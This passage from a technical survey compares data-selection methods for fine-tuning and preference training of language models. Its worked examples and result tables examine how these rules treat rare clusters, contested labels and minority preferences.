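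Yu and colleagues chose 10,000 of the 196,000 examples in WizardLM's training set. Their one-time method draws from each k-means cluster in proportion to its size and favors high-quality examples within it. Their other method chooses the same total over three rounds and reweights the clusters between rounds. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Random draw | Clusters, once | Clusters, reweighted |
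|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.3 | 54.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.6 |

Clustering accounts for most of the gain over a random draw. Reweighting added less than a point for two models and lowered Llama 3's score by 1.6 points, leaving it slightly below random. Llama 2 supplied the feedback for all three models, so the Llama 3 result may mean only that feedback from one model works poorly for another. Reweighting with reward model scores beat choosing once for Llama 2, but reweighting with perplexity or GPT-4 ratings did about as well as choosing once.

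### Refreshing the subset every epoch

IterIT replaces examples instead of adding them. It scores difficulty as the ratio of two perplexities, where perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text:

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{\text{perplexity of the answer given the request}}{\text{perplexity of the answer alone}}.$$

A low ratio means the request already helps the model predict the answer. The program multiplies this ratio by a measure of how much distinctive vocabulary the answer contains. After each pick, it cuts the value of the words and phrases in that answer, usually to a tenth, so the next pick tends to contain new ones. Each epoch uses 5% of the pool.

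Jia and colleagues compared refreshing the subset during training with keeping the first subset for all three epochs. Keeping it fixed consistently lowered the average score over seven benchmarks. Both runs had the same number of training steps, but the refreshed run saw more distinct examples. On Alpaca, the subsets for the first and third epochs had a Jaccard similarity (shared examples divided by all examples in either) of 70.55%, so about 17% of the third subset was not in the first.

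Their other results for Llama 3 8B on Alpaca suggest that reselection matters less than diversity. Ranking by difficulty once gave an average of 55.21, and ranking again each epoch gave 56.29. Adding the vocabulary term to the second method raised the average to 58.74. When the vocabulary term was computed on requests instead of answers, the version that reselected each epoch scored 55.83, below the 56.51 of GraphFilter, an existing greedy method that combines similar scores and selects once. The two comparisons between selecting once and reselecting don't isolate reselection exactly, because the methods also differ in small details, but the effect is about a point in either direction.

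### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*LEAD* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test. It selected 15,000 examples from about 600,000 to train Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each example by the model's loss on it. One round of selection gave an average of 63.16 over four benchmarks, and repeated rounds gave 64.33. Half of that gain came from HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. Smoothing each example's score over time and adding an estimate of how its loss would change raised the average by another 2.3 points, to 66.62. A single reading of the loss is therefore noisy, and repeated selection can choose examples because of that noise.

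Gains also shrink with more rounds. *InstructDiff* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,000 of 10,000 mathematics examples for Qwen2.5 7B by comparing the original model with a partly trained copy. Three rounds gave averages of 31.63, 32.89 and 33.24. The selections also depended on the model family. Those for two Qwen2.5 models overlapped by a little over 60%, while those for Qwen and Llama models overlapped by only 15–20%, which fits the poor transfer from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

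*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several selectors in one codebase. On the MMLU knowledge test with Mistral 7B, a version of LESS that reselects during training scored 45.2%, against 42.9% for TSDS, the density-corrected method, which selects once. With Llama 3.2 3B the gap was much larger, 45.0% against 34.5%. On Qwen3 14B, however, TSDS scored 72.1% and a reselecting method based on changes in loss scored 71.0%. The selectors also score examples differently, so these gaps don't measure the effect of reselection alone. The Mistral results are also oddly low, since all the Mistral 7B models in *LEAD* scored above 61% on the same test. Part of the advantage may come from how well each method works with a weak training setup.

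### What feedback does to small clusters

None of these comparisons tracked a minority viewpoint, but the formulas show how feedback could help or remove one. In the rule that Yu and colleagues use, the model answers prompts it has already trained on, and a reward model scores both its answer and the reference answer in the data. Let $s_j$ be the average amount by which the reference answer wins in cluster $j$. The cluster's new weight is

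$$w_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{s_j}{\sum_c s_c}\, w_j^{\text{old}}.$$

The paper describes the rule inconsistently, as giving less weight to clusters that are hard for the model and as choosing more from challenging ones. The formula can do either, depending on how the reward model scores the reference answers.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 examples, clusters A (600) and B (360) are common and cluster C (40) is rare. The first round picks 100 examples in proportion to cluster size, so four come from C. After the model trains on these examples, a reward model scores the reference answers in A and B at 0.7 on average and the fine-tuned model's answers at 0.5, a gap of 0.2. The fine-tuned model's answers in C score only 0.2.

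If the reward model scores C's reference answers 0.8, the gap is 0.6. C's weight before rescaling is 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, compared with 0.12 for A and 0.072 for B, so C gets 11% of the second round. If the reward model instead scores C's reference answers 0.25, perhaps because they express an unusual view, the gap is 0.05 and C gets 1%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60 | 36 | 4 |
| Round 2, C's reference answers score 0.8 | 56 | 33 | 11 |
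| Round 2, C's reference answers score 0.25 | 62 | 37 | 1 |

The model is equally bad at C in both cases. Over two rounds, C gets 15 places in one case and five in the other. It would have got eight if the shares had stayed proportional.

Each new weight multiplies the old one, so the effect compounds. If the gaps stayed the same, a third round would give C 27 places in the first case, more than the 25 examples it has left, and a quarter of a place in the second. A reference score of 0.2 would make the gap zero, and C's weight would then be zero in every later round, whatever the model learned. The method is designed to remove clusters of broken text this way, but it also removes valid clusters that the reward model scores too low.

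Small clusters also get the least reliable scores. If the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4, C's average over four prompts has a standard error of 0.2, while A's average over 60 has one of 0.05, so bad luck on four prompts could remove C. If the budget were too small to give C any places in the first round, C would have no score.

Selecting by high loss avoids this dependence on a reward model, since a rare group that the model being trained handles badly keeps a high loss. But garbled text also keeps a high loss, because the model may never learn to predict it. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) reports that loss-based selection lowered the average quality of the chosen examples from 0.65 for a random draw to 0.51. It also covered a narrower range of skills, and the model's score on its worst task fell from 49.8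 to 43.2. Farthest-first selection in a fixed embedding space had a worst-task score of 50.6. This is weak evidence, because the paper doesn't name the model and lists its datasets only as candidates.

Some rules exclude examples before feedback from training could get them selected. IterIT scores the whole pool only once, at the start, and permanently drops all but the most difficult 15%. Su and colleagues discard the tenth of the pool whose loss rose most, or fell least, after a short training run, because they consider it too hard for the model. Removing both this filter and a matching one for examples that are too easy lowered the mathematics average from 31.69 to 29.10. But training on majority answers could also raise the loss on dissenting answers to the same questions, and the filter could then discard those answers. In later rounds, the comparison model has been trained on the previous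 selection, so a view left out of the first round could fail the filter again because it was left out.

A rule can instead reserve some probability for every cluster. *LEAD* chooses among seven difficulty levels with a bandit algorithm, which favors options that have paid off while still trying the others. Each level's probability is

$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{7},$$

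so with $\gamma = 0.06$ none falls below about 0.9%. But as Lin and colleagues describe it, the program always takes the level with the highest probability instead of drawing at random, so the minimum alone never gets a level chosen.

Pretraining provides more direct evidence that feedback can help small sources. Liang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven sources of text and used a bandit algorithm to adjust each source's share during training. With 30 billion tokens, the five sources that each made up less than 5% of the data all ended with lower loss than under fixed shares. The loss was 2.255 instead of 3.163 on GitHub, and 2.713 instead of 3.215 on Wikipedia. With only 6 billion tokens, both of those sources had slightly higher loss than under fixed shares. Each text was labeled by source, and even the smallest source had hundreds of millions of tokens in the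 larger run, whereas a minority view in fine-tuning data usually has no label and far fewer examples.

### The added computing cost

Reselecting data during training requires repeated training and measurement. To reach 1,100 examples, DiverseEvol trains eleven models on 100, 200 and so on up to 1,100 examples, which takes six times as much training as a single run on 1,100. It also embeds all 15,011 examples in Dolly ten times. If embedding an example takes a third of the computation of training on it, a common rough estimate, the whole procedure takes about one and a half times as much computation as training on all of Dolly for three epochs. Selecting in rounds makes more sense when people must label each new batch, as they may with preference pairs.

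IterIT limits computation by rescoring only the 15% of examples it kept, so it never reconsiders the other 85%. For Alpaca's 52,000 examples and three epochs, it computes 52,000 + 2 × 7,800 = 67,600 difficulty scores, 30% more than scoring once. Rescoring the whole pool each epoch would take 156,000.

Rescoring every example quickly becomes impractical as the pool grows. Lin and colleagues report that one round of difficulty scoring on 600,000 examples takes about 98 processor-hours. *LEAD* runs one initial pass of 10.3 hours, then reuses the losses that training already produces. CDIS, which a later section covers, reuses old gradient features. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026), which selects both the data and the parameters to train, found only small gains from a second data selection. Most of the extra computation came from rescoring the candidates.

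## Selecting preference pairs

An instruction example has one request and one answer, but a preference pair also has a rejected response and a label. One can therefore select for diversity in the prompts, the responses, or the differences between chosen and rejected responses. The choice among these matters most when two people disagree about the same pair.

### Opposite labels on the same pair

Suppose a prompt asks how to tell a friend that their business plan is weak, and one response is blunt and the other gentle. If two people prefer different responses, their preference pairs contain the same text with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

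A selector that embeds only the prompts gives these examples a similarity of 1, so it treats one of them as a duplicate. It can instead use a difference vector,

$$v = \phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l),$$

where $\phi$ is an embedding of the prompt $x$ together with a response, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Reversing the label turns $v$ into $-v$.

| What the selector compares | How two opposite labels look |
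|---|---|
| Prompts | Identical |
| Prompts and both responses, without the label | Identical |
| Chosen responses | As different as the embedding makes the two texts |
| Difference vectors, by cosine | As different as possible (−1) |
| Difference vectors, by determinant | Identical |

When two annotators label the same pair in opposite ways, the difference vectors are $v$ and $-v$, which have a cosine distance of 2. A pair whose difference vector is orthogonal to $v$ is only 1 away. After picking the first label, k-center selection would therefore choose the opposite label before the unrelated pair, even if the opposite label was a mistake.

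The determinant criterion sums the matrices $vv^\top$, and since $(-v)(-v)^\top = vv^\top$, it can't distinguish $v$ from $-v$. For example, if the sum starts from the identity matrix, picking $v = (1, 0)$ gives a determinant of 2. Adding either $(1, 0)$ again or $(-1, 0)$ then raises it to 3, while adding $(0, 1)$ raises it to 4. The log-determinant with plain cosines has the same problem, which the $(1+\cos)/2$ correction described earlier fixes by treating opposite labels as unrelated.

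Dropping one of the labels as a duplicate changes what the model learns. At the start of DPO, the model in training is identical to its reference, so the two examples have gradients of equal size in opposite directions. If both are in the same batch, the gradients cancel, and the model doesn't learn to prefer either style. If the selector keeps only one, the model learns to prefer that style as if nobody had disagreed.

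### Large reward margins

Most selection rules for preference data score each pair on its own. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, favor pairs with a large margin, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. They compute it in two ways:

$$m_{\text{ex}} = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad m_{\text{im}} = \frac{s(y_w) - s(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

The external margin $m_{\text{ex}}$ uses a separate reward model. The implicit margin $m_{\text{im}}$ uses DPO's implied score $s$, without its factor $\beta$, to compare a 3-billion-parameter model before and after a short DPO run on 2,000 random pairs.

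They favor large margins because noise shrinks the preferences a model learns. Suppose one response is better by a true gap of 2, but noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal chance. The probability of preferring it is then either 98% or 50%. The average is 74%, which corresponds to a gap of only about 1. Pairs with large measured margins counteract this shrinkage, and noise is less likely to have reversed their labels.

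The two margins correlate only weakly, so the method combines them. It converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, rising in a straight line from 0 at a margin of −2 to 1 at an upper limit set from the data. It then merges the two:

$$P = \frac{P_1 P_2}{P_1 P_2 + (1-P_1)(1-P_2)}.$$

With an upper limit of 6, two margins of 4 give a score of 0.9, while margins of 4 and 0 give 0.5. If one margin is −2 or lower, the pair scores zero unless the other margin is at the upper limit, in which case the formula is undefined.

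Deng and colleagues also tested pairs with margins near zero and pairs with the most negative margins. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 pairs, for datasets of summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue, and general requests.

| Selection | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
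| External margin, largest | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit margin, largest | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Combined rule | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

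Selecting pairs with large margins by a single measure did not always work better than selecting them at random, but the combined rule did on all three datasets. Llama 3 8B trained on the 10% of UltraFeedback selected by this rule had a length-adjusted win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3% when trained on all pairs and 12.3% when trained on a random 10%.

### Small implicit gaps

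Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compute the same kind of implicit gap but keep the pairs where it is smallest. They argue from the DPO gradient, whose size for each pair is proportional to

$$\sigma\bigl(s(y_l) - s(y_w)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the implied score defined in the first section. A pair with a gap of 3 has a weight of 0.05, and a pair with a gap of zero has a weight of 0.5. Pairs the model already ranks confidently therefore teach it little.

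But the gaps come from a different model that has already had preference training. The model about to be trained starts with a gap of zero on every pair, so all the weights are equal at first. The argument works only if the other model's gaps predict which pairs will stay hard later in training.

In experiments on four datasets, training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps worked better than training on a random 10%. Reward models were 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is designated as better. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate 0.9 to 1.3 points higher, and its win rate matched or exceeded the one from training on all pairs.

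### Contested pairs under the two rules

The two rules lead to opposite choices because Deng and colleagues treat a small gap as a sign of an unreliable label, while Qi and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model has more to learn.

For example, suppose 100 people label each of two pairs, and 95 agree on the first pair and 70 on the second. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly has the following gaps.

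| Labels | Number | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, majority | 95 | 2.94 |
| Second pair, majority | 70 | 0.85 |
| Second pair, minority | 30 | −0.85 |
| First pair, minority | 5 | −2.94 |

With a budget of 20 labels, the large-margin rule keeps 20 majority labels for the first pair and none for the second, contested pair. The small-gap rule keeps all five minority labels for the first pair and 15 for the second, so the model would learn the opposite of what most people prefer on both pairs. If the dataset had only one label per pair, the rules would rank the labels the same way, but the developer couldn't see which labels were in the minority.

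The small-gap rule selects minority labels first because it ranks pairs by the signed gap, not its absolute size. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable and leave them out of their theoretical argument, but their procedure doesn't remove them. One of their results suggests that keeping them does harm. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, reward models trained on the smallest-gap 5% were right 62.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the smallest-gap 10%. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because the 5% subset has about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as their UltraFeedback subset, which gave 73.3% accuracy. The pairs with the lowest gaps may include many wrong labels. The poor results that Deng and colleagues got from the most negative margins fit this explanation.

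As with pooled labels in general, neither rule can distinguish a wrong label from a minority preference.

### Agreement among sub-preferences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, work with data where each label covers only one aspect, such as honesty or helpfulness. They train a small reward model for each aspect. For a pair labeled on aspect $k$, they then calculate its preference divergence,

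$$\text{PD} = -\sum_{k' \ne k} g_{k'},$$

where $g_{k'}$ is the reward gap that the model for aspect $k'$ predicts, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The rule keeps the pairs with the most negative PD, where the other aspects support the label.

Suppose somebody labels a pair for honesty, and the models for three other aspects predict gaps of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The pair's PD is −1.9, so the rule is likely to keep it. If the predicted gaps are instead −0.7, −0.4 and 0.2, the PD is 0.9, and the rule is likely to drop the pair.

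On UltraFeedback, keeping 30% of the pairs this way gave Llama 3.1 8B a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 26.1%. Training on all pairs gave 21.1%, a random 30% gave 19.6%, and a filter based on a single overall reward model gave 23.3%. Raising the share of conflicting labels from 10% to 30% lowered the win rate to 16.4% with all pairs, but only to 24.7% with the agreement rule.

Zhang and colleagues assume that conflicts arise mainly from poor data quality rather than real trade-offs between aspects. In the business plan example, the blunt response might win on honesty and lose on every other aspect. The agreement rule would then drop the honesty label even if that label were correct. If each reward model represented a group of people instead of an aspect, the same formula would drop labels on which one group disagreed with the rest.

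All three rules are one-shot, so near-copies can fill the budget.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

Active selection means choosing which pairs people should label. Most methods repeatedly select a batch, collect labels and update the reward model. When a pair is selected, it has no label yet to tell $v$ from $-v$, so it doesn't matter that the determinant criterion can't distinguish them.

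D-optimal design, a classical statistical method, chooses comparisons that reduce the overall uncertainty about a model's parameters. Suppose the probability of preferring the first response is $p = \sigma(\theta^\top v)$, where $\theta$ is a vector of unknown weights and $v$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The method maximizes the determinant of

$$M(S) = \lambda I + \sum_{i \in S} p_i(1-p_i)\, v_i v_i^\top,$$

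where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. A greedy version picks the pair with the largest marginal gain in the log-determinant,

$$\log\bigl(1 + p(1-p)\, v^\top M(S)^{-1} v\bigr).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.05 when $p$ is 95%. The factor $v^\top M(S)^{-1} v$ measures how poorly the chosen pairs cover the direction of $v$, so it promotes diversity.

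Uncertainty can outweigh diversity for many picks. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the pool has many pairs along (1, 0) with $p$ at 50%, and some along (0, 1) with $p$ at 95%. If the predictions didn't change, the greedy rule would pick 18 pairs in the first direction before picking any in the second. The greedy rule therefore favors contested pairs, which the large-margin rule tends to drop. However, it treats disagreement between two people as noise in measuring one shared $\theta$.

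Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply D-optimal design to the last layer of a reward model but avoid the greedy loop. They start from the determinant for the whole candidate pool and calculate how much it would change if each pair had slightly more weight. Up to a constant, each pair's score is

$$p(1-p)\, v^\top M(\text{pool})^{-1} v,$$

and the program keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Selection within each batch is therefore top-k. Pairs in crowded directions get lower scores, much like in the density correction described earlier, but two near-copies get the same score and the program can pick both.

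The study compared eight methods on two dialogue datasets, using responses from three language models and repeating each experiment five times. The two D-optimal versions ranked responses more accurately and were more stable than the others. They outperformed both a method that used only uncertainty and one that used only the spread of the difference vectors, which suggests that combining the two helps. Reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiment had no human disagreement.

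Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design can spend labels on questions that are already settled. It considers how wide the confidence interval for $\theta^\top v$ is, but not whether the interval includes zero. An interval from 0.5 to 2.5 is wide, but the first response is already the likely winner. An interval from −0.2 to 0.4 is narrower, but the winner is still unclear. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

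$$D(v) - |\hat\theta^\top v|,$$

where $D(v)$ is half the interval's width and $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate. The first interval has a half-width of 1 and a midpoint of 1.5, which gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The second has a half-width of 0.3 and a midpoint of 0.1, which gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rule picks the second.

Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. In their example, the pairs lie in $d$ independent directions and only one is a near-tie, with a gap of $\varepsilon$. A rule that always picks the widest interval needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 directions and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. A contested pair gets extra labels because the goal is to find the more popular response in every pair.

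### Two tests from 2026

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared nine ways of choosing which two responses to label. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 language models wrote candidate responses. A reward model estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, the selection method picked two responses, and a language model judged them. The researchers then used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

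The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO gains are averages over four benchmarks, and the reward model gains are on RewardBench 2. The last column gives the judge's average scores, out of five, for the chosen and rejected responses.

| Pair selected | DPO gain | Reward model gain | Chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 | 4.5 / 3.6 |
| Best of four random responses, with one of the others | 3.6 | 28.7 | 4.7 / 3.8 |
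| Best and worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 | 4.9 / 1.6 |
| A large and a small Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 / 2.9 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 | 3.7 / 3.2 |
| Two likely best responses (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 | 4.9 / 4.6 |
| Two likely best responses (MaxMinLCB) | 1.6 | 23.0 | 4.9 / 4.7 |
| Likely best and worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 | 4.8 / 2.0 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 | 4.7 / 2.1 |

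The last two methods are new and need only two judged responses per prompt. Their DPO gains support the large-margin rule, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The evidence for reward models is weaker. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated both methods with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the single result for random pairs. The average DPO gains, 11.4 and 10.1 points, were still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

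This kind of selection probably avoids most disagreements between people, since almost everyone may prefer a response rated 4.8 to one rated 2.0.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the candidate responses. The method first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins in either direction. The study compared it with random pairs across several judges, tasks and models of up to 7 billion parameters, with three random seeds per setting.

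Active selection had a higher average win rate than random selection in only 10 of 27 settings, and each cycle of selection and training took 20.2 times as long (181 seconds against 9). With three GPT-5 judges of different sizes, random selection won by 4 to 7 points. Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in the model's general abilities, but in one setting the model collapsed under active selection and not under random selection. Win rates could be misleading. One collapsed model gave empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts but still had a win rate above 70%.

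The two studies may disagree because their responses came from different sources. Thirty models produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a selector can find large quality gaps. Responses from a single model are probably more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them.

Selection can still help in online DPO if it happens after labeling. Deng and colleagues kept 5,000 of 20,000 newly labeled pairs in each of three rounds, and the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 44.5% to 48.5%. This selection shortens training, but every pair still has to be labeled.

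### Which of these studies test diversity

Deng, Zhang, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues test how informative or reliable individual pairs are. None of their rules lowers a pair's value when the selected set already has a similar one. Melikidze and colleagues list explicit diversity constraints as future work, and Oh and colleagues list diversity-based selection. Zhao and Jun's rule discourages repetition indirectly, because labeling one pair narrows the intervals of similar pairs. Shen and colleagues test diversity directly, but on pairs without labels, so their results don't show what happens when a selector must choose between opposite labels.

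Qi and colleagues directly test two diversity methods from instruction tuning on labeled pairs, using ZIP and DiverseEvol's multi-round k-center selection as baselines. Each method kept 10% of the pairs. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models and length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates for DPO.

| Dataset | Reward model: random | k-center | ZIP | DPO: random | k-center | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
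| SHP | 68.8 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 16.6 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Skywork | 71.9 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 19.6 | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| RLHFlow | 73.9 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 18.6 | 17.5 | 18.3 |

For reward models, both diversity methods beat random selection on all four datasets. For DPO, k-center selection did so on only one dataset and ZIP on two. Many of the differences are about a point or less, so some could be due to chance. RewardBench labels only one response in each pair as correct, so a reward model that learned a minority preference would lose accuracy wherever the labels match the majority preference.

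## Whose preferences reach the model

Pair-selection rules can only select from labels already collected. A minority preference may be missing from those labels because no candidate response expressed it, no annotator held it, or the dataset's makers averaged it out when combining labels.

### Candidate responses

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If a model offers four secular answers, an annotator who wants a religious one has to pick among them, and the label doesn't record the preference for a religious answer.

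A survey of 15,000 adults measured how far models and people diverge, using nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose one of four responses to each. One response was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The other three differed in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. Most prompts used one of two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy and tolerance).

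People's choices varied widely on both scales within every country, though the scales explained little of the difference between countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which values each answer expressed. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant, compared with only 41% of the human scores. The models varied more in other languages, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

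The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis excludes every case where a participant chose Llama's default answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The exclusion is sound because the default usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, giving that side two of the four options. But people also chose the default more often than the 25% expected from an even split.

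Preference datasets usually get their candidate answers by sampling one or more models several times independently. Averaged across the 21 models, four independent answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase these rates. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a 60% chance of getting at least one would require 23 answers.

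Zhang, Milli and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by requesting all four in a single prompt, which asked for responses that "represent diverse values." Coverage of survival values rose to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely, as in a determinantal point process. The experiment compares joint with independent generation and does not test dataset pruning. It does show a limit on pruning, because if 85 sets in 100 contain no traditional answer, no selection rule can recover a preference for one from those sets.

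### What models learned from each kind of candidate set

The next experiment tested whether training could steer a model toward each end of the two scales. It used prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and three sources of candidate responses: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and sets that Llama 3.3 70B generated jointly. For each target value, a GPT-4o judge chose the response that best expressed it. The researchers then adapted the 8-billion-parameter Llama in four ways: putting ten examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The table shows how often the judge found more of the target value in the adapted model's answers than in the original model's, so 50% means no change.

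| Target value | Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Examples in prompt | 49.0 | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Traditional | Supervised fine-tuning | 49.5 | 56.3 | 69.6 |
| Traditional | DPO | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Traditional | GRPO | 51.2 | 58.3 | 82.7 |
| Survival | Examples in prompt | 40.1 | 49.4 | 42.8 |
| Survival | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.9 | 61.4 | 73.9 |
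| Survival | DPO | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Survival | GRPO | 49.2 | 65.0 | 79.6 |

Across both model sizes and all four target values, joint generation gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was the survival value with examples in the prompt, although the paper describes an improvement in every case. Joint generation helped even with values the models already favored. For self-expression, the DPO win rate was 95.8% with joint generation, up from 67.6% with independent samples from one model. A model learns little about a value from a preference pair if both responses express it equally.

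GPT-4o supplied the labels for the training experiment and graded the results, and no human minority took part. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of traditional values when the candidates differ enough. A win means only that an answer expressed more of the value, but people may not find that answer more useful. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for joint generation covers only these two scales.

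### Who does the labeling

They then used joint generation to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same responses.

Even a project with this aim had trouble recruiting a representative group. The Indian sample was 69% male, and only 4% were over 55. Older annotators often needed help by video call to use the software. The instructions were in English, so everyone needed to know some. In the United States, 77% of annotators had at least a post-secondary degree. A second round of recruitment and a balanced subset of 2,215 people reduced the imbalances in age, gender and ethnicity, but not in education.

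Older datasets drew on far fewer people. Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue had 115 annotators, and 28 of them supplied most of the labels. If 5% of a population holds some view, a random group of 28 has a 24% chance of including nobody who holds it. Outsiders often can't check how large or varied the group was. According to an analysis cited by Xu and colleagues, developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

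### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues analyzed MultiPref and HelpSteer2, as mentioned earlier, in *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024). They recovered the individual labels behind both datasets and sorted a sample of disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per disagreement.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
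| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Few of these disagreements concern politics or morals. In an ordinary dataset, a minority preference is more likely to be a preference for short answers than a different worldview. Losing that preference still makes the model worse for the users who share it, but a study of such data can't show what happens to religious or political minorities.

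### Averages and single winners

Dataset makers often combine several annotators' labels into one before anyone selects data. HelpSteer2 originally gave only the mean of its annotators' scores. Scores of 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 have the same mean as five scores of 3, so a user of that release could not tell a divisive response from a mediocre one. The release also left out the examples with the most disagreement. Its makers have since published the individual labels.

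Choosing one winner per prompt also loses information when several responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each prompt. Their motivating example is the question of when Malaysia became independent, which could be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the three judges, so keeping a single winner would discard at least one of them.

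That percentage does not show that the discarded answers represent different cultural views. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgment were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses that a majority accepted. The written justifications are better evidence of cultural differences, because in them some participants defended a discarded answer on coherent local or practical grounds.

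### What a 70/30 split becomes

As the first section noted, when 70 people in 100 prefer response A to response B, a Bradley–Terry reward model fits a score gap of $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. For a gap of $r$, its total loss is

$$-70\log\sigma(r) - 30\log\bigl(1-\sigma(r)\bigr).$$

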